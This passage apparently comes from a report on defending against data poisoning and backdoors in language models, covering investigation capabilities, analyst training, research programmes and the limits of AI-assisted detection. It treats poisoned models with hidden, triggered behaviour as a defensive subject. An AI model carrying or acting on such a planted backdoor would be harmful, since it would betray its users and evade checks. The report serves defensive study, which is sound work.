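| Get access to training data and logs | Weeks or months | Privacy rules, suppliers' contracts and engineering work |
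| Write detection rules and fallback procedures | Months | Reducing false alarms |
| Learn to investigate a planted backdoor | Months, then regular practice | Creating realistic exercises |
| Screen web-scale data reliably | Unknown | Unsolved research |
| Trace a fault without the original training data | Unknown | Unsolved research |
| Remove poison without retraining | Unknown | Unsolved research |

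Training need not take much time. If each of ten analysts spent five days on a course and two on exercises, the team would use 70 working days out of about 2,200 a year, or roughly 3%. Deciding what to teach may be harder. Plexal and GCSCC say the body of knowledge for AI security training is "not yet clearly defined", and they warn against giving everyone too much information. A manager who buys AI systems and an analyst who investigates them need different courses.

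More training for analysts won't solve the research problems, and more funding may not solve them quickly. IAPS wants new US government research programmes on detecting hidden behaviour in models, securing AI infrastructure and controlling AI systems that may be compromised. The TrojAI programme had similar aims when it started in 2020, and its final report was still pessimistic about language models.

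AI tools could shorten some of the training. A language model can explain unfamiliar training code, write a database query or draft a detection rule for an analyst to check. It could also have helped the router company find the 60 poisoned tickets that its text search missed, because it can match differently worded phrases with the same meaning, such as "keeps looping amber" and "amber light loop".

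The tools are less reliable when the poison looks ordinary, as the Phantom Transfer experiments showed. An analyst who relies on them could also make the programmers' mistake of accepting a plausible answer without checking it. If a tool and the suspect model come from the same poisoned pretrained model, they may have the same fault.

AI tools may also speed up research into detection and repair, but attackers can use them to design better poison. Faster research would not remove the mathematical limits on testing described earlier, which also apply to tests that AI systems design.
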